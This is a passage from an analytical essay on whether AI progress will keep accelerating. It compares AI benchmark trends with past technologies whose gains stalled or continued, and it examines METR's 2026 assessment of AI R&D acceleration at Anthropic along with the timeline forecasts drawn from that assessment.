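Becker has since become less confident that the delays will matter, because models may reach remarkable milestones before growth in computing power slows. The trend in the 50 per cent horizon supports this. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and needs just under four doublings to reach a working month of about 167 hours. That would take until about May 2027 if it doubles every four months, or until spring 2028, around when the slowdown begins, if it doubles every seven. The slowdown is more likely to affect the 80 per cent horizon. Todd puts that at about one hour for Opus 4.6, so it needs more than seven doublings to reach a month, which would take until the second half of 2028 at the faster rate and until 2030 at the slower one.

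### Shrinking gains on MMLU

Sceptics can also misread a short series. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research faces diminishing returns because yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. No model can score above 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, however quickly the models improve.

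The formula behind the ECI shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 45 per cent of the questions correctly and improves by the same amount every year on the underlying capability scale.

| Year | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | – |
| 1 | 61.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 95.5 | 3.8 |

Steady improvement produces almost the same decline in gains as El Louadi reports. In the last year of the example, the model gains fewer than four points but still makes only about half as many mistakes as the year before. A fall in gains from 16 points to 4 is therefore not evidence of a slowdown.

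The spending figures are more relevant. They fit the finding that steady progress needs growing effort, and that finding is a real objection to forecasts that expect progress in proportion to spending. The figures don't show that progress has slowed, or that AI can't contribute to the research effort.

El Louadi also presents a chart of AI's prediction errors from 2012 to 2025, calculated from the growth of training computation and a scaling law rather than measured. The errors fall along a smooth line with no sign of a sudden acceleration, but a calculation of this kind gives a smooth line however the models actually performed.

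The steady improvement in the table also depends on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. Claims that AI is "hitting the wall" or improving exponentially can therefore both result from the choice of vertical axis. The MMLU scores in the table are compatible with steady progress but do not establish that progress was steady. To find out, forecasters need tests that are neither too hard for the older models nor too easy for the newer ones, and Epoch AI names the shortage of such tests as the limiting factor in its study.

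## Past technologies whose rapid gains levelled off, and some whose gains did not

It is too early to tell how AI's current run of progress will end, but decades of history show what followed rapid gains in other technologies. Aircraft speed, processor clock speed and nuclear fusion all improved so fast for a time that informed people expected much more progress than followed. Transistors and solar panels, however, kept improving for half a century.

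A slowdown is evidence against the assumption that progress keeps pace with effort only if the effort continued. If governments stop paying for faster aircraft and aircraft stop getting faster, that is consistent with the assumption. The relevant facts about a slowdown are therefore how fast the gains had been, what ended them, and whether people were still trying as hard.

### When the effort went elsewhere

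Until the mid-1950s, the speed record for aircraft rose by an average of 16 mph a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the old record by a wide margin, and over the next nine years the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year. Progress then nearly stopped. An American SR-71 spy plane reached 2,194 mph in July 1976, and that record still stood 40 years later, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) from the FAI, the federation that certifies such records. The record covers only aircraft that take off under their own power, which excludes the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber that flew about twice as fast in 1967.

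Airliners were slower in 2009 than in the 1960s, cruising at 480 to 510 knots compared with 525 for the Boeing 707, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* In that article, MIT professor Mark Drela gives fuel economy as the main reason. Newer engines get their thrust by moving a lot of air fairly slowly, which burns less fuel but works best at lower speeds. Faster airliners were technically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it served a small, expensive market and many countries banned it from flying supersonic over land because of the noise.

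The American ban on supersonic flight over land dates from 1973. In June 2026 the US aviation regulator proposed replacing it with a noise limit (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The final noise standards are due by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). Airliner speed may therefore start rising again after half a century, partly because of a change in the law.

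Manufacturers meanwhile worked on fuel consumption. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, calculate that new jets in 2024 burned 43 per cent less fuel to carry a tonne one kilometre than new jets in 1970, an improvement of about 1 per cent a year. Improvement has stalled since 2020, but the effort again changed too, so we cannot yet blame the technology. A completely new design usually cuts fuel burn by about 15 per cent, but manufacturers have turned to fitting new engines to old designs. According to ICCT, the research organisation that published the study, regulators certified six new aircraft types a year at the peak in the late 1990s and fewer than one a year after 2020.

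Aircraft speed is therefore weak evidence against the assumption. It is better evidence that buyers can lose interest in a measure while it is still improving, which would also make an extrapolation of the trend wrong.

Fusion is harder to classify. A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei to release energy, and its fuel must be hot, dense and well insulated at the same time. Researchers combine these requirements in the triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the results of experiments since the 1950s. Among tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that confine the fuel with magnets, the record triple product rose about 40,000-fold between a Soviet experiment in 1969 and the American TFTR in 1995. It doubled every 20 months on average,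 a little faster than the number of transistors on a chip. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure since.

Most of the gain came early. The record doubled about every 14 months until 1984, then about every four years until 1995. American funding for fusion fell over part of the same period. A review panel found that spending had peaked at more than $700 million a year, in 1997 dollars, during the 1970s and 1980s, according to a summary by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Spending had halved by 1990, and a further cut took it to $244 million in 1996. Congress then had the programme restructured, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). Japan and the European Union had larger programmes by then, so effort worldwide probably fell less than in the United States.

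The goals also changed. JET, a European tokamak in England, ran its last two campaigns with full-power fuel in 2021 and 2023. Its operators wanted to practise long pulses and prepare for ITER, a much larger international reactor, not to break the triple product record. They did set records for the energy released in one experiment, first 59 and then 69 megajoules.

The triple product can also mislead. TFTR owed its record to extremely hot fuel, and in 1997 JET came closer than TFTR did to producing as much energy as it used, with a lower triple product. The tokamak record also leaves out the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses its fuel with lasers. In a December 2022 experiment, the facility got 1.5 times as much energy out of the fuel as the lasers had put in, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13 times.

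Funding has since risen. The federal fusion energy programme had $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), though that is only about $400 million in 1997 prices. Private investors put in nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. Wurzel and Hsu list two machines, SPARC and ITER, whose designers expect to exceed the old record by a factor of about eight or nine. SPARC, a private tokamak, is projected for 2027 and ITER for 2039. If SPARC succeeds, the long gap will look more like a result of what governments chose to build, but if it fails, the slowdown after 1984, which began before the deepest cuts, will look more important.

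### Slowdowns despite continued effort

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose much more slowly after 2004, although chip companies had not lost interest in it. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, according to *CPU DB*, a history of processors based on an open database. By 2004 Intel was selling chips that ran at 3.6 billion cycles a second (3.6 GHz), according to Sperling (2014) in *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?*. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average for 33 years. Ten years later, Intel's comparable chips ran at 3.5 GHz, with short bursts at 3.9 GHz. Its fastest desktop chip of 2024 could reach 6.2 GHz.

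Heat ended the trend. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make everything on the chip 1.4 times smaller. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and if voltage falls by the same factor, they can raise the clock speed 1.4-fold while each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

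In the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed by the same proportions as before left each transistor using as much power as the larger one it replaced. Twice as many transistors in the same area therefore produced twice the heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power consumption as the limit on further growth in single-processor performance, which had improved by more than 50 per cent a year until about 2004.

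The industry had expected clock speeds to keep rising. In 2002 Intel still talked about a "10 GHz space", but AnandTech, a hardware review site, pointed out that by early 2004 Intel was instead promising several processor cores on one chip in its presentations. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, runs to 2016. Its points from 2001 onwards come from an industry roadmap published in 2002, so most of them are projections. The roadmap's projection for 2016 was almost 29 GHz.

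Bloom and colleagues found that research on denser chips kept growing as clock speeds levelled off, and companies stopped pursuing higher clock speeds only after heat had prevented further gains. Clock speed is therefore direct evidence against the idea that a long, smooth trend will continue as long as people keep funding it.

Computers went on getting faster by other means. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test between 2017 and 2024, and scores rose over that period. But the fitted trend is a straight line, so the percentage gain shrinks each year. Much larger gains came from chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, including those laboratories now use to train AI. These chips suit only work that programmers can divide into parallel parts.

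Drug development is a clear example of effort growing much faster than results. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, an inflation-adjusted fall of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

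The paper is especially relevant to AI because some of the industry's research tools had improved enormously in the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Like AI's current gains in coding, these gains multiplied one part of the work without multiplying the final output.

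Scannell and colleagues suggest four causes. A new drug has to be better than all the older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety failure and rarely relax the rules later. Companies spent too freely when profits were high. They also relied too much on testing vast numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which was faster but may have been worse at finding drugs that work in people. Two of these causes have little to do with ideas running out, and an AI laboratory wouldn't face them in the same form, so the 80-fold figure is a poor guide to how quickly AI research gets harder.

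*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of new drugs per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and had since risen somewhat. It attributes much of this to better information about which biological targets matter, which lets companies abandon weak candidates earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024.

### Three plateaus in AI

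In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It used a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, thought that machines might be translating in several important fields within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation research over roughly the next decade.

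They then asked a committee, ALPAC, to judge the results. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It also found the computer translations from 1954 more readable than recent ones, because the 1954 team had chosen simple sentences to translate.

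Funding had grown during those years, so the disappointment counts against the assumption. A more basic fault in Dostert's forecast was that it extrapolated to ordinary text from a computer's translation of a few chosen sentences. After 1966 the agencies withdrew most of their money, so the quiet decade that followed shows little about what more effort would have achieved.

Machine translation improved again when researchers changed their approach. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began building systems that learned to translate statistically from large collections of translated text. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and human raters found about 60 per cent fewer errors than in the previous version.

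Progress in speech recognition stalled while researchers were still working hard on it. Error rates on recorded telephone conversations fell quickly in the 1990s but slowly in the following decade, even though DARPA, the US defence research agency, started a programme in 2002 to cut them sharply and several large companies had teams working on the problem. In a 2010 essay, *Rest in Peas*, the writer Robert Fortner declared the technology dead, arguing that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 and that more data and computing power made no difference.

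A year later Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft reported that a deep neural network had cut the error rate on a standard telephone test from 27.4 per cent to 18.5 per cent. In 2016 another Microsoft team reduced it to 5.9 per cent, matching professional transcribers. Fortner's point about the plateau was fair, but it applied only to the methods of the time. Extra effort brought little until someone found a better approach. Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but cheaper computing and larger collections of recorded speech had only recently made deep ones practical.

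Driverless cars improved quickly at first. In March 2004 DARPA offered a prize for driving about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than seven and a half miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2007, six finished a 60-mile course on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars.

Investors then put in tens of billions of dollars, far more than the race teams had had, but useful products came slowly. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the desert race. General Motors gave up on its own driverless taxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. By 2026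 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities and was still expanding.

Driverless cars never stopped improving. The 2004 and 2005 races measured whether a car could finish a course once, but a taxi service needs a car that almost never makes a serious mistake over millions of miles, including in situations its designers didn't foresee. Forecasters could not estimate from the distances driven in those races how much work that would take. METR's headline time horizon has a similar weakness, because it describes the length of tasks that a model completes half the time.

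### Gains that continued

While clock speed stalled, the number of transistors on a chip kept following Moore's law, sustained by the same growing research effort. Intel's 1971 chip had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium 4 it introduced in early 2004 had 125 million. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion, almost exactly on the same trend.

Solar panels also improved for decades as the effort put into them grew. According to Our World in Data, a panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total capacity ever installed. To keep the price falling at this pace, total capacity had to double about every two years, and subsidies in Japan, Germany and China helped it do so.

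For several years in the mid-2000s, solar prices stopped falling because purified silicon was scarce. The technology had not reached its limit, and prices fell by roughly nine-tenths over the following decade.

DNA sequencing beat expectations, but its fastest gains lasted only about four years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funds. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7 million in October 2007, halving about every 20 months. The centres then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Over the next four years the cost halved every five months and reached about $8,000. From 2011 to 2022 it fell to about $500, halving every two and a half to three years, which was slower than before the switch.

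A lack of research effort doesn't explain the slowdown. Illumina, which makes most of the sequencing machines, more than tripled its research spending between 2011 and 2020. It had little competition for much of that time and so less reason to cut prices, so the fall in laboratories' costs may understate the technical progress. Even so, a single change of method had produced most of the gain, and no comparable change followed.

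The table extrapolates each technology's gains at the pace of its fast period, which was 1971 to 2004 for clock speed and transistors.

| Measure | Fast period | If the pace had continued | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | 1956–1965 | 9,900 mph in 2026 | 2,194 mph |
| Tokamak triple product | 1969–1995 | 200,000 times the 1995 record by 2025 | No new record |
| Processor clock speed | 1971–2004 | More than 600 GHz in 2024 | 6.2 GHz |
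| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2007–2011 | A hundredth of a cent in 2022 | About $500 |
| Transistors on a processor | 1971–2004 | Nearly 100 billion in 2023 | 92 billion |

The forecast for clock speed is about 100 times too high, and the one for transistors is almost perfect. Both extend trends of the same length, based on Intel chips from the same years. An engineer in 2004 who knew that voltages had almost stopped falling could have told which forecast would fail, but a forecaster with only the two curves could not have.

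People have also predicted limits that technologies later passed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin, and a year later the record was around 125 kelvin.

Deep learning has passed many such limits. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense that statistical tricks shouldn't be able to pass. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, in a sentence where changing one word changes the answer. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model scored about 90 per cent. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd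 Schema Challenge*, which accepts that AI beat the test but denies that this proved the machines had common sense.

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making models larger might soon stop helping. GPT-4 came out a year later and was clearly more capable than its predecessors, though Marcus was right that models would continue to invent facts. Besides making models larger, laboratories added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, much as speech researchers had changed methods a decade earlier. Forecasters can therefore be right about the limits of one method and still be wrong about the whole field.

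### What followed sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is a more systematic test. It looked for moments when a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

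AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend.

Grace, who led the work, noticed that jumps often came with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

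Some of the changes in the rate of progress were large. After a jump in 1987, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year until 1993, compared with 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 mph a year before jet-powered cars arrived and by 164 mph a year afterwards. The brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by about 0.5 per cent a year until the 1940s and then by 90 per cent a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

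This is the best historical evidence for expecting a burst's faster pace to continue for a while, though how long it continued varied from a few years to several decades. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts at ordinary pressure has risen little since 1993, and most of the gain since 1987 came within the first year or two. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, the best superconductor would now work at about 40 °C.

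The figure of 14 out of 15 also doesn't show how often a change of pace follows a jump, which is what a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know. It shows only that most sharp changes of pace came with a jump. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and in 14 of those 20 a lasting change accompanied a jump. But many trends had several jumps. If only one jump in each of the 14 trends came with a lasting change, the share would be 14 out of 88 jumps, or about one in six. The true share could be higher, and the smaller jumps may include errors in old data.

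In some cases, progress almost stopped after a period of rapid gains. The height of the tallest structure on earth rose from about 13 metres to 146.5 metres in around a century, as the Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the largest British warships. But those warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for 40 years, and the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. A curve of this kind can fit past data well without showing where growth will stop, and the same is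 true of the hyperbolas that fit recent AI progress.

The investigation included two measures of AI, and neither jumped ten years or more ahead of its trend. The best chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend, although that trend was based on just two years of data. AlexNet mattered mostly because of the improvement that followed, which its contest score could not reflect.

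### How far the cases can be trusted

Hindsight biases this selection of technologies. People remember supersonic flight and fusion because they disappointed, so plateaus are probably overrepresented. The extrapolation table has the same problem, because four of its five fast periods end where the pace is now known to have changed, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known where that point was. Someone who extended the clock speed trend in 1985 would have been right for almost 20 years.

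Examples of sustained progress have the opposite bias. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and few people remember technologies that improved quickly for three years and vanished. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequencies of jumps it found as upper limits. Grace lists as an open question how a more random sample of trends would behave.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, energy and electronics, for which at least ten years of price and production data were available. For each past date, it forecast later costs from the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened. Assuming a steady exponential decline in costs worked fairly well, and a rule that ties costs to total production worked slightly better.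 Improvement at a long-established rate is therefore more dependable than a list of famous disappointments suggests. However, the sample favours technologies that succeeded well enough for someone to keep records, and the paper tested long-run rates, not bursts. Production also usually grew exponentially, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when effort stops growing.

People did almost all the research on these technologies. Chips helped engineers design better chips, but only a little. The slowdowns therefore show what happened when people supplied most of the research effort. They don't rule out that a technology could keep accelerating by contributing enough to its own research. The long successes don't support that possibility either, because people supplied the extra effort.

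The history is more relevant to the obstacles that such a technology would meet. Extra researchers, human or AI, would still have had to get heat out of a chip, and drug companies would still have had to wait for clinical trials. AI systems doing research might have found ways around some of these problems sooner, as people eventually did with parallel chips and neural speech recognition. Whether they would do so fast enough to sustain a burst of progress depends on how closely AI research resembles these fields. The most direct evidence comes from laboratories that already use AI for much of their research.

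## The 2026 acceleration at Anthropic and the forecasts drawn from it

The most detailed public account of such a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to review its data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

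### How much faster

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the METR team held this view, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay gives the new slope on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15.

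The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

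The ratio also depends on the comparison period. METR noted that Anthropic had progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent scores would give a ratio of 1.6.

The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace, as Mowshowitz accepts. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and it dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. These extra scores make a lasting change more likely, and they raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

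METR had other evidence that AI was close to doubling the pace. Brinsa describes a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that the gain was still below twofold. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR still agreed with Anthropic, in its companion review of the risk report, that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

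### What caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay quotes one who favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was a "non-AI factor". METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

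According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress from speeding up again in the coming year. This finding is more informative than an outsider's guess because METR could ask the people who would run into a bottleneck first. Still, engineers don't always foresee limits. Intel, for example, was talking about 10 GHz processors two years before clock speeds stalled.

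Readers can't check the reasoning about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

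Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders can see part of the rise in benchmark scores themselves, but for the 80 per cent figure they have only METR's judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

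Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she uses the doubling to infer the labour uplift required to produce it.

If AI speeds up only the algorithms, doubling overall progress requires them to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of that progress, and two and a half times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

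Better algorithms require both labour and experiment compute. Under a Cobb-Douglas rule with equal shares, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

That would be enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it, because the laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 and calls it very uncertain. Jones's equation shows how much this adjustment matters. The table describes a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. It assumes equal shares, no penalty for working in parallel (λ = 1) and experiment compute that grows at its usual rate. It gives labour as a multiple of what the laboratory would have had without AI.

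| Time at the faster pace | Labour needed if r = 2 | Labour needed if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 times | 6 times |
| 4 months | 11 times | 19 times |
| 12 months | 32 times | 169 times |

Cotra's tenfold figure fits a few months of faster progress and returns to research effort (r) of about 2. If r were 1, a full year of faster progress would have required a labour uplift far larger than Anthropic's staff report. If the measured doubling is right, either r is well above 1, or most of AI's contribution is only months old, or some input besides labour has grown faster than usual.

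In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well. But staff voted with emoji, and METR, which had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review, treated the result as very loose evidence.

The staff could also have overstated their gain by a factor of two and still have come close to METR's estimate. If half of progress comes from algorithms, and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a twelvefold uplift would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, and a sixfold uplift would make it 1.7 times as fast. The staff may also have meant something narrower than Cotra does. Her tenfold uplift is equivalent to researchers thinking, reading and doing everything else ten times as fast, whereas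 someone answering a poll may be thinking only of the tasks they hand to Claude.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has passed a threshold in its own safety policy, one the company told investors it "may imminently meet". The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI is the reason. METR's comparison period includes the slow stretch before late 2025, so its ratio of 1.9 would be lower if measured against Anthropic's fastest earlier rate. Anthropic may well have been close to the threshold in October, but the published numbers don't show that the company had passed it.

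### What the measurement says about bottlenecks

A speed-up of this size would be impossible under some rules for combining labour and compute. Under the CES rule with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double research output if experiment compute is fixed. The table shows what different speed-ups would require if algorithms normally account for half of progress.

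| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed, Cobb-Douglas | Labour needed, CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times | Unlimited |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times | Impossible |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | Impossible |

Nearly all of Cotra's range for algorithms, 2 to 3, is above the ceiling. So METR's result is evidence about bottlenecks as well as speed. If AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, this version of the CES rule is wrong for Anthropic in 2026. The rule could still be right if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range. A milder version, which gives chips a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, is consistent with the result either way, because it puts the ceiling on algorithmic progress at 3.3 times the usual pace, which Anthropic hasn't reached.

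Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws much the same conclusion. He thinks the result rules out the strong bottlenecks he has seen economists defend, but not a shortage of computing power a little later, which he always considered more plausible. It also leaves open how much progress depends on algorithms that work only at larger training scales.

Davidson separates two questions that many readers of METR's report treated as one: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating on the same chips. He now expects automation much earlier. He has changed his view on the second question only moderately, because most of the new evidence concerns one step in the feedback loop. Better models added much more research labour than he had expected, but he learned less about how far extra labour raises total research effort.

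Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute has probably grown faster than usual, which would also change the ceiling. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a laboratory has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but chips for experiments are a separate input.

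Tadepalli uses a rule from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs rise to 2.5 times their normal path, software progress is also 2.5 times as fast. Labour then accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Fifty-five per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

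AI would still be an indirect cause, since it made the extra chips worth buying. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because an acceleration that needs chips to keep pace with AI labour can last only while the company can get them. It would also be weaker evidence against bottlenecks, because 2.5 times the chips would raise the ceiling under the CES rule from 2 to 5.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

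*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives new dates from the *AI 2027* forecasters. It estimates from METR's figures that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (Eighty per cent of a doubling is a factor of 1.8 if the causes add, or about 1.7 if they multiply.)

They now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it a little differently from before, as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They used six methods to help make this forecast.

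| Method | What it assumes | Date for the SAR | Feedback from better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | No |
| Labour uplift | The gain that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's work keeps moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 | No |
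| Uplift per ECI point | Each point speeds up research by a steadily growing factor | July or December 2027 | In part |
| Davidson's simple model | Acceleration sustains itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 | Yes |

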